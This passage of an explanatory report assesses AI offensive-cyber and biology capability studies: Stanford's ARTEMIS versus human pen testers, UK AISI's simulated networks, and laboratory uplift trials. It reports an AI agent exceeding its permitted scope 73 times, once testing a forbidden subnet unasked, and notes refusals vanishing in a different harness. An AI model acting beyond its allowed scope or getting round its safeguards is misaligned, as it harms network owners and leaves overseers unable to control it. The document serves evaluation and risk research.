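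ARTEMIS's reliance on text also hurt it elsewhere. Eight of the ten people found a critical flaw that gave control of Windows machines through a web page. ARTEMIS missed it because it could not handle the graphical interface, and reported only minor faults on the same device. It also raised more false alarms than the people did. In one case, it took a web server's normal response as proof of a successful login, but a person looking at the screen would have seen at once that the server had sent it back to the login page.

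Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that it had missed but the human testers had found. It found each of them at least once, so they concluded that it struggled to recognise promising patterns rather than to carry out attacks. This is reasonable, but on a network of 8,000 machines, a client is paying testers in large part to know where to look.

The agent version that cost $18 an hour, the study's best-known figure, used only GPT-5 and beat five of the ten human testers. The mixed version beat nine but cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The headline of Security Boulevard's *For $18 an Hour Stanford’s AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* (2025) combined the first version's price with the second's ranking.

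Both prices cover the fees for using the models but not the wages of the person supervising them. The $60 is an average salary converted to an hourly rate, and the testers in the study earned far more than that. At the fee they received, human testers cost about $290 per valid finding, compared with about $66 for the mixed version over its first ten hours. The agent was probably still cheaper with a student supervising it, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

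### What "better than nine of ten" supports

Ten people is a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random from the profession, nine wins out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 99.7% for the share of all testers ARTEMIS would beat. For the GPT-5 version, which beat five, the interval is 19% to 81%. Each version ran only once, so luck may also account for some of the gap between them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants for proper statistical tests.

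The ten testers were also not a random sample. They were people the researchers could reach who would accept $2,000, a flat fee that gave them no financial reason to look for additional flaws. It is unclear whether this made them better or worse than typical professionals. The head of the testing firm came seventh of the ten, which suggests that a strong record does not guarantee a good result in ten hours on an unfamiliar network.

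Tester 1 had done a significant amount of research on the network before the official start, so ARTEMIS might have ranked first under equal conditions. But Lin and colleagues designed the second version of their agent after studying how Tester 2 had worked on the same network. That could have tailored the agent to this network in ways that would not help it on another.

The mixed version's rank changes little under other scoring rules. It would fall to third if severity were ignored (behind Tester 2), if severity counted double (behind Tester 4, by less than a point), or if only the number of valid findings counted. Its exact place depends more on any penalty for false alarms, since losing more than 2.6 points for each of its two rejected submissions would put it behind Tester 2. Under any of these rules, it still beats at least eight of the ten testers.

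A bigger problem is that the test was shorter than a normal engagement, which lasts one or two weeks. The best human testers tended to use a flaw to get deeper into the network, which takes time, whereas ARTEMIS tended to submit it and move on. More time might therefore have helped the humans more, but ARTEMIS was the only participant still submitting findings after eight and a half hours.

The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The study therefore measured how well people and agents find flaws, but provides little evidence about whether they could do so unnoticed. The security firm TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* argues that such agents succeed through the number and breadth of their attempts, which gives defenders a chance to interrupt them. An alert security team would have caught some of the human testers too,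 so it's uncertain how the ranking would have changed.

The single network matters for a similar reason. A department full of Unix machines suits an agent that works through text commands. In a company that runs mostly on Windows and manages its equipment through web pages, ARTEMIS's trouble with graphical interfaces would probably have hurt its performance more.

Lin and colleagues reply that their set-up was still the most realistic in the field because it used live systems and working professionals. They plan to build copies of the environment, where tests can run for longer and others can repeat them, and to record what defensive tools detect. Their claim to realism is fair. The result supports the conclusion that, in 2025, a well-built agent could keep up with good professionals in a short search for flaws on one loosely defended network.

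### Later comparisons

The models in the Stanford study are now old. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two of OpenAI's newer models beat the most difficult simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Repeating the Stanford comparison with current models would be valuable, but work on live networks is expensive. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, say that cost keeps even organisations that test their live networks this way from doing so regularly. Happe and Cito used a realistic test network for their study.

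Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that a leading model can now carry out every stage of an attack by itself "against a real network". Booz Allen is a consultancy with an interest in selling cyber defence. Even if a model can complete an attack, that does not show how it would rank among professionals.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Beyond Automation*, although they too used a test network. They matched 40 testers in pairs by experience and gave each person eight hours. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model they picked partly because it rarely refused such work. They also ran the same system once by itself. They used the same severity points as the Stanford study but added nothing for complexity.

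| | Average score | Average valid findings | Reached the internal network | Went outside the agreed scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 26.75 | 5.6 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| People with AI | 65.95 | 15.3 | 13 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| AI alone, one run | 76 | 22 | No | Yes, 73 times |

The agent's score agrees with the Stanford result, since the agent easily beat the average unaided professional. The highest score, 158, went to a person working without AI. The agent never got past the outer part of the network, where it kept working on one web application that produced many findings but no way into the internal network. Most of the people who reached the internal network with AI help did so through a different application, and some had told the AI to switch when it got stuck. ARTEMIS instead tended to leave a device too soon, but in both studies the agent was worse than the best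 people at deciding where to spend its time.

No agent went outside the permitted scope in the Stanford study, but in the later study the agent did so when working by itself, as did most of the people using it, even though they had given it explicit limits. In one case it discovered a forbidden subnet and began testing it without being asked. Different models and closer supervision could both explain the difference. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the limits through network controls, because neither written instructions nor human supervision proved reliable.

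Wider evidence also suggests that agents have trouble linking the stages of an attack. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026. The review found that agents handle single steps well but often lose track of which password, machine or route belongs to which part of the job. Many of the models studied are older, so the success rates reported probably understate what current ones can do.

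### What a puzzle contest leaves out

Many tests of hacking skill use capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve security puzzles and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a 2026 contest on the training platform Hack The Box, AI-assisted teams solved challenges faster, while the top human team solved more of them. These contests are good for comparing speed and technique, but every puzzle has a solution, and players know when they have found it. On a live network, testers find nothing useful on most machines, and they have to decide when to give up on one and whether the evidence for a flaw is good enough to report.

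On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, GPT-5 solved 45.9% inside CyAgent and 48.6% inside ARTEMIS, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the Stanford network, GPT-5 scored 19.4 inside CyAgent and 53.2 inside ARTEMIS. Someone who had seen only the puzzle results would have thought the two agents equally dangerous. Laboratory results can also overstate how well an agent will do on a live network. In a study that Markovic cites, Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, but it found nothing at Stanford.

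A live test also gives the organisation a list of flaws to repair, and Stanford's staff fixed every one before publication. Together, the ten human testers found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two of them noticed. An organisation that replaced its human tester with an agent would gain some findings and lose others, so it would do better to use both if it can afford to. Testing firms already seem to be moving towards using both. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 81% of providers of threat-led tests, which imitate the methods of real attackers, use AI beyond the experimental stage but give it limited autonomy.

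The organisation also needs staff to check the reported findings. In the study by Yu and colleagues, experts had to examine 411 claimed findings from the people with AI and 139 from those without. They rejected about a quarter of the AI-assisted claims. Some reports listed a real flaw under the wrong machine, which would have sent the repair team to a computer that didn't need fixing.

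## Simulated company networks built by the UK government

Live networks make realistic tests but are hard to reuse. Nobody can repeat the Stanford comparison, for example, because the university has since repaired the flaws. Testers can reset a simulated network after every attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has built several. In April 2026 a model completed one of them, a small and weakly defended network, for the first time. By December two models had beaten the hardest network AISI had built, in every run that finished.

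### The Last Ones

AISI began testing AI models' hacking skills in 2023, first through chat and later with capture-the-flag puzzles. It built cyber ranges because each puzzle tests a specific skill, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. The puzzles were also becoming too easy. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

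A range called The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from the first survey of the machines to full control of the network. The attacker starts with access to the network, and the designers left a weak route for it to find. No security team is looking for intruders, and actions that would set off alarms carry no penalty. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16.

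AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours for the whole attack. The estimate isn't based on timing people on the range, so it isn't a human baseline. It is also rough, since an earlier AISI estimate for the same attack was 14 hours. The result therefore can't show whether Mythos Preview is better or worse than an expert, who might also fail to finish in some attempts.

The average number of steps completed overstates how close models are to finishing. In the best run before Mythos Preview, an agent completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimates that those steps account for only about 6 of the 14 hours of human work.

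Models also get further when testers let them use more tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that models read and write. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100 million limit. Developers usually charge by the token, so an attacker can pay for a longer run without needing more skill. A test with a small budget can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is.

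AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the parts that resemble an ordinary office network, so the failure gave little evidence about its ability to attack industrial controls. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Because the newer version of Mythos Preview was an update rather than a new model, an organisation that reviews its defences only when a developer launches a new model could miss a change like this.

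### How small errors add up

The arithmetic of the ten-part freelance project also applies to long attacks. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is

P = p^n

The middle column of this table applies the formula to a 32-step attack. The last column shows the result if the agent can retry each failed step once, which changes a step's reliability from p to 1 − (1 − p)².

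| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing, no second tries | Chance of finishing, one second try per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 97% | 38% | 97% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

Raising the success rate per step from 97% to 99% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it nearly doubles the chance of finishing a 32-step task. Under the strict assumptions of the middle column, Mythos Preview's completion rate of 3 in 10 corresponds to a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and the newer version's 6 in 10 corresponds to about 98.4%.

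Real attacks do not fit these assumptions very well. An agent with 96.3% reliability at every step would complete about 18 steps on average before its first error, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. It may have failed mostly at the later, longer steps, although ten attempts are too few to rule out chance.

The assumption that errors are final matters more. An agent that fails one step in ten almost never finishes without retries, but if it gets a second try at each failed step, it finishes about as often as an agent that fails one step in a hundred. Agents can keep trying on an undefended range, but on a defended network someone may notice the first failure and lock the account or disconnect the machine. The same agent could therefore do very well on a range without defenders and badly on a similar network with an alert security team, and the difference is larger for longer attacks.

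### Cyber time horizons

AISI also measures hacking ability with METR's time-horizon method. Two ranges are too few for this, so it uses a separate set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It reports the 80% horizon and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

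In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The first rate would multiply the horizon by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. Other groups' results show similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period from METR's results on software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten professional security experts. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7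 months since 2024. It also estimated that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% success rate on tasks of about three hours.

These studies used different tasks, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the horizon has been doubling every four to six months. But they all used much the same method, so they would share any error that comes from measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans.

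The horizons of the newest models are far less certain than the trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take humans eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few human completion times for any of them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too after AISI removed the token limit. Like METR's tasks, these six are now too easy to show how long the newest models' horizons are.

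AISI says it can't calculate a horizon without the limit because success rates are too high. The limit keeps the models comparable by holding down their performance, so the horizons are useful for tracking progress but a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

AISI needed a test that the newest models would not pass immediately. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports the first results. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the security architecture. SpecterOps has a commercial interest in this kind of testing. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises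 ready-made ranges for AI developers and includes a note from AISI thanking the company for its work on the earlier ranges.

The designers of The Last Ones knew that an attack could succeed because they had planted a route, but they planted none in Zero Energy. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could find and exploit a route without help in a network whose designers had considered likely threats and put the design through a security review. An expert search found no complete route into the network. This suggests that any route was hard for people to find, but it is not a measured human baseline.

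The network's defences resemble those of a well-run company. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network has three separate domains for corporate work, management and research. This separation keeps an intruder who takes over an office computer from automatically getting into the research systems. Users have a single sign-on, the most powerful accounts have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run protective software.

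Each model started on a machine with network access but no internet connection or login details for the company's systems. AISI gave it only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research domain's Windows machines by obtaining the main administrator's credential.

### Two models that always succeeded and one that never did

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
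| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

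Dividing the median costs by the median times gives about $10 an hour for GPT-6 Astra and $11 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the newer model was cheaper almost entirely because it finished sooner. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the limit in AISI's time-horizon tests. At the $60 hourly rate used in the Stanford study, $168 would buy just under three hours of a penetration tester's time. Without a human baseline, we don't know how long an expert would need to break into Zero Energy.

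The best-known figure comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with that run, but the median run took nearly three times as long. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range. As Thesis9 points out, that compares building a test with passing it, so it does not show that the model is faster than people.

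The way the two Astra models succeeded also surprised AISI. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges. Unlike many agents in the review Markovic describes, both Astra models evidently kept track of their work well enough to finish attacks that usually lasted many hours. AISI says the results support the "Critical" rating for hacking ability, the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework.

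The jump from no successes to nothing but successes on Zero Energy suggests that the attack contains one or two very hard obstacles, so that a model nearly always finishes if it can solve them and always fails if it can't. An attack made up of many slightly risky steps would tend to produce scores in between, like the 3 in 10 and 6 in 10 on The Last Ones. If so, success rates on a range like this are of little use for predicting when a model will succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, and its score of zero was no indication that AISI would see a perfect score from another OpenAI model before the end of the year. A record of how far each failed run got would be more useful for predicting the next result.

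### What twelve successes in twelve runs can support

A perfect score does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed every time. A model with a true success rate of 90% would still win twelve times in a row in about 28% of such tests. To find a lower bound, statisticians look for the success rate at which twelve straight successes would be very unlikely. A 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the lower bound p satisfies

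p^12 = 0.025

which gives p = 0.025^(1/12), or about 74%. If the true rate were any lower, a run of twelve successes would happen less than one time in forty. The same method gives intervals for AISI's other results.

| Range and model | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview in April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
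| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap so much that luck could explain the newer version's higher score on The Last Ones. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did, a further sign of real improvement. The two Astra models can't be told apart by success rate, only by time and cost.

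All of these intervals describe repeated attempts on the same network. More runs on Zero Energy would narrow its interval but would not show how much success varies between networks. If each network counts once, GPT-6.2 Astra has succeeded on one network out of one, and the formula gives a lower bound of 2.5%. Even that bound assumes that AISI picked Zero Energy at random from the networks of interest, but AISI built the range for this purpose.

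### Defenders, the head start and safeguards

The lack of active defenders is probably the most important limit on the Zero Energy result. Protective software ran automatically, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders or responding to them. GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for 15 hours and experimented as it went, which would have given a real team many chances to notice odd activity and cut the model off. The Stanford comparison had a similar gap. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that its test does not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network.

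An error in the network's configuration also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but the test became one of assumed compromise, in which the attacker starts with access to the internal network. It therefore provides almost no evidence that the models could have broken in from outside.

The error matters less for the comparison with April, because attackers in The Last Ones also started with access to the network. The Astra models got from a first foothold to full control against much stronger defences than Mythos Preview had faced. Thesis9 says that AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is. The next version will test attacks from outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold inside.

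AISI turned off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. This was the right choice for measuring ability, but the results don't show what a member of the public can do with the released product. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and it offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. How much this should reassure planners depends on how well those controls work, and at Stanford, one model's refusals disappeared in a different harness.

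Several smaller limitations made the range easier. A Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials was off because it did not work well with the simulation. This mattered because the whole goal was to obtain a credential. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, though many real companies are also two months behind. The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and no equipment left over from older systems. The models therefore had less to search, but also fewer neglected machines like those that agents and people exploited at Stanford.

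The test may also understate the danger. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could all improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that human guidance could help a great deal, but it used a weaker model, and the Astra models may need less guidance.

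### A cross-check on real software

FrontierCyber, an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, provides a check on AISI's results because it uses real software instead of one invented company's network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp increase in capability. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, and it solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. Irregular concluded that attackers who used the model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems.

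However, GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with its eleven successes on Zero Energy. The most likely explanation is that the two testers mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy followed many good defensive practices, but it had a configuration error, lacked one protection and was missing the last two months of security updates. A target without such gaps could well have stopped the model. Both results are consistent with a model that can defeat a carefully designed network if someone has made a mistake in setting it up.

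Irregular also scores models on short, separate tasks that it calls Atomic Challenges.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

As with the Cybench puzzles, the large difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra was not visible on the short tasks. Sol was only six points behind on simulated network attacks, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

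Zero Energy had no defenders, so models had little need to hide. The Astra models' success there depended mainly on finding and exploiting weaknesses, which GPT-6 Astra did clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra was no better than Sol at evasion, where it failed nearly half the time. AISI has said it plans to add a security team to the range, and the gap between the two models may then be much smaller.

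## Biology on paper and in the laboratory

An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack entirely through a computer, but laboratory biology still needs a person to handle the cells, liquids and instruments. A model's usefulness therefore depends on what that person can do with its advice. In early 2025 models began to outscore virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. That summer, researchers put 153 beginners in a laboratory for eight weeks and gave half of them access to such models. Very few people in either group completed the core tasks, and the group with the models did no better.

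### Virologists and models on the same questions

SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological threats, published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Each of its 279 questions describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeoverBench's page *Biological weapons development*, which tracks models' scores, the questions cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find on the web.

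Virologists set the human baseline by answering questions they had not seen before. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the experts' accuracy at a surprisingly low 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no image. Much of this comes from the format. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 77% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right only 21% of the time (0.77 to the power of 6). A model that made half as many errors, judging each statement correctly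 88.5% of the time, would score 48%, more than twice as high.

TakeoverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 48%, though perhaps on a different set of questions. In November 2026, Beam was among the highest-scoring models on the text-only questions. SecureBio also found that an unreleased model exceeded the previous best scores on written biology questions. Models clearly passed the expert average some time ago, so comparing them with experts now does little to distinguish one new model from another.

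*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical method to estimate each question's difficulty together with each model's ability. It found that many tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones, which are also thought to matter most for real risks. A combined index described in SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* has also risen from one generation of models to the next. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they refuse risky questions.

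Some newer tests are closer to everyday work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which an agent has to interpret raw experimental data, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. Earlier tests often used figures chosen for publication, which are usually much clearer. The new tasks still use experiments that someone else has already done.

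### What the experts' score leaves open

A reader who sees only "experts: 21.1%" cannot tell what a model has beaten. For the virology test, the table goes through the baseline items in STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues.

| What STREAM asks for | What it means for the virology test |
|---|---|
| Who the people were and how the testers recruited them | "Virologist" covers many specialties, and a person tested outside their own would score lower. |
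| Human scores, and differences from the AI's test | The 21.1% applies only to the text-only questions, so it is the wrong baseline for a model's score on all 279. |
| How the testers got people to perform at their best | The experts had at most half an hour and could not ask a colleague, as they normally would at work. |

If o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists, about 6% did at least as well as the model. A security planner may care more about those virologists than about the average one.

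*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with STREAM. All three reports included some version of the virology test but gave different details about it.

STREAM also asks developers to say which result would rule a dangerous capability in or out. While models scored worse than experts, a low score was some evidence that a model was not dangerous. METR points out that developers lost this reassurance once models overtook the experts. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, though, because the test includes no experiments. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could complete the whole checklist and still know little about what a user could achieve in a laboratory.

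Zhang and colleagues came closer to laboratory work by testing people with access to models, although the tests were still on paper. They gave questions from eight benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some participants could use AI models, while others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline, they also beat the experts, who had worked without AI. The time limits, up to 13 hours for some tasks, may have helped them.

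The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were evidently discarding good answers or failing to get them. The novices' gain was still very large, and it came from much the same models that the beginners in the laboratory trial would use.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares high scores on written tests to memorising a driver's manual, which does not show how well someone drives.

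None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they were beginners at laboratory work but not typical members of the public. After the participants took a four-hour course on using AI models, the researchers randomly assigned 77 to a group with models and 76 to a control group. Both groups could use ordinary websites and videos. The first group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

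The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, worked alone, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

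| | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Grew cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

The main outcome, specified in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

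The secondary results mostly favour the models. Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was significant among all participants. AI helped most clearly with growing cells, where people who had it succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among those who attended regularly, the difference in success was significant (P = 0.025).

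That last result calls for some caution because Hong and colleagues did not adjust for having tested several tasks, and they used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit and so reaches significance more easily. Leaving out people who stopped coming also weakens the protection of random assignment, because the models may have influenced who stayed.

Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps. The group with AI was ahead on 21 of them, all except the final step of assembling DNA. This suggests that the models helped people get started and make progress, although the 21 results are not independent evidence, since someone who gets through an early step is more likely to reach the next.

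### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

A significance test measures how likely a result at least this good would be if the models made no difference. Here that probability was about three in four, but a group with moderately useful models could easily have produced the same result.

The main comparison settles little, because its confidence interval ranges from the models cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. There were only nine successes in total, and two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

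The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Detecting a difference that large requires only about 75 people per group. At the success rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need almost 350 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but it rests on more assumptions than the main comparison, and the researchers decided on the analysis only after seeing the results.

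The trial gives a better estimate of the success rate than of the ratio between the groups. Four of 77 people succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 13%. The success rate may also be more useful to security planners, because it suggests that few beginners with mid-2025 models could have done all three tasks in eight weeks, regardless of how the control group performed.

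Most specialists had expected more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out, including virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast for the AI group was 27%, about twice the top of that interval. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off, with a median of 40%.

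### Hands, advice and questions

One explanation for the disappointing result is that beginners lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing a job and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how a technique should look. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users also became less convinced that the models were helping them.

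Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) described a similar limit. They said they rely on sight, touch and even smell to judge a problem. One said AI could draft small parts of an experiment but could not connect the different stations in the laboratory. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that also found researchers using AI heavily but getting less help from it in the laboratory. These are people's impressions of their own work, not measurements of what they achieved.

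The trial's results don't fit this explanation very well. Growing cells depends heavily on careful technique and visual judgement, yet more than half of the control group managed it, and the models helped most with this task. Assembling DNA begins with a problem that can be solved entirely on a computer, which the models often got wrong.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans followed this up with a team from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials for assembling DNA, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, which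 had originally made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

Counting only the 29 people who had a workable plan raises the success rate at the practical stage from 12 in 56, or 21%, to 12 in 29, or 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those with a bad plan might have failed even with a good one, and the people who found a workable plan were probably more capable than the rest, so 41% is best read as an upper estimate. The other 17 people with a workable plan still failed, so a lack of practical skill was still a serious obstacle, though not the only one.

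The same study provides the best evidence that the models were too old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. As a rough illustration, if newer models had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed this task instead of 12. The number completing all three core tasks would have risen by less, because people would still have had to produce the virus. SecureBio also wrote the virology test, so it has some interest in showing that good written answers matter, but the notebook evidence is specific enough to take seriously.

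The novices also seem to have used the models poorly. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Zhang's finding that models did better alone than with a novice supports this explanation. However, participants in the trial who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because struggling participants may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit.

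The effects of poor questions and old models are hard to separate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled badly written questions much worse than the 2026 models did. If newer models can infer what a confused beginner needs, the beginner's lack of skill with AI will matter less, even without extra training.

### What other trials can add

A smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States gave a more encouraging result for AI. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five with OpenAI's o1 finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would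 still occur about one time in four. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates do not show what beginners could do alone.

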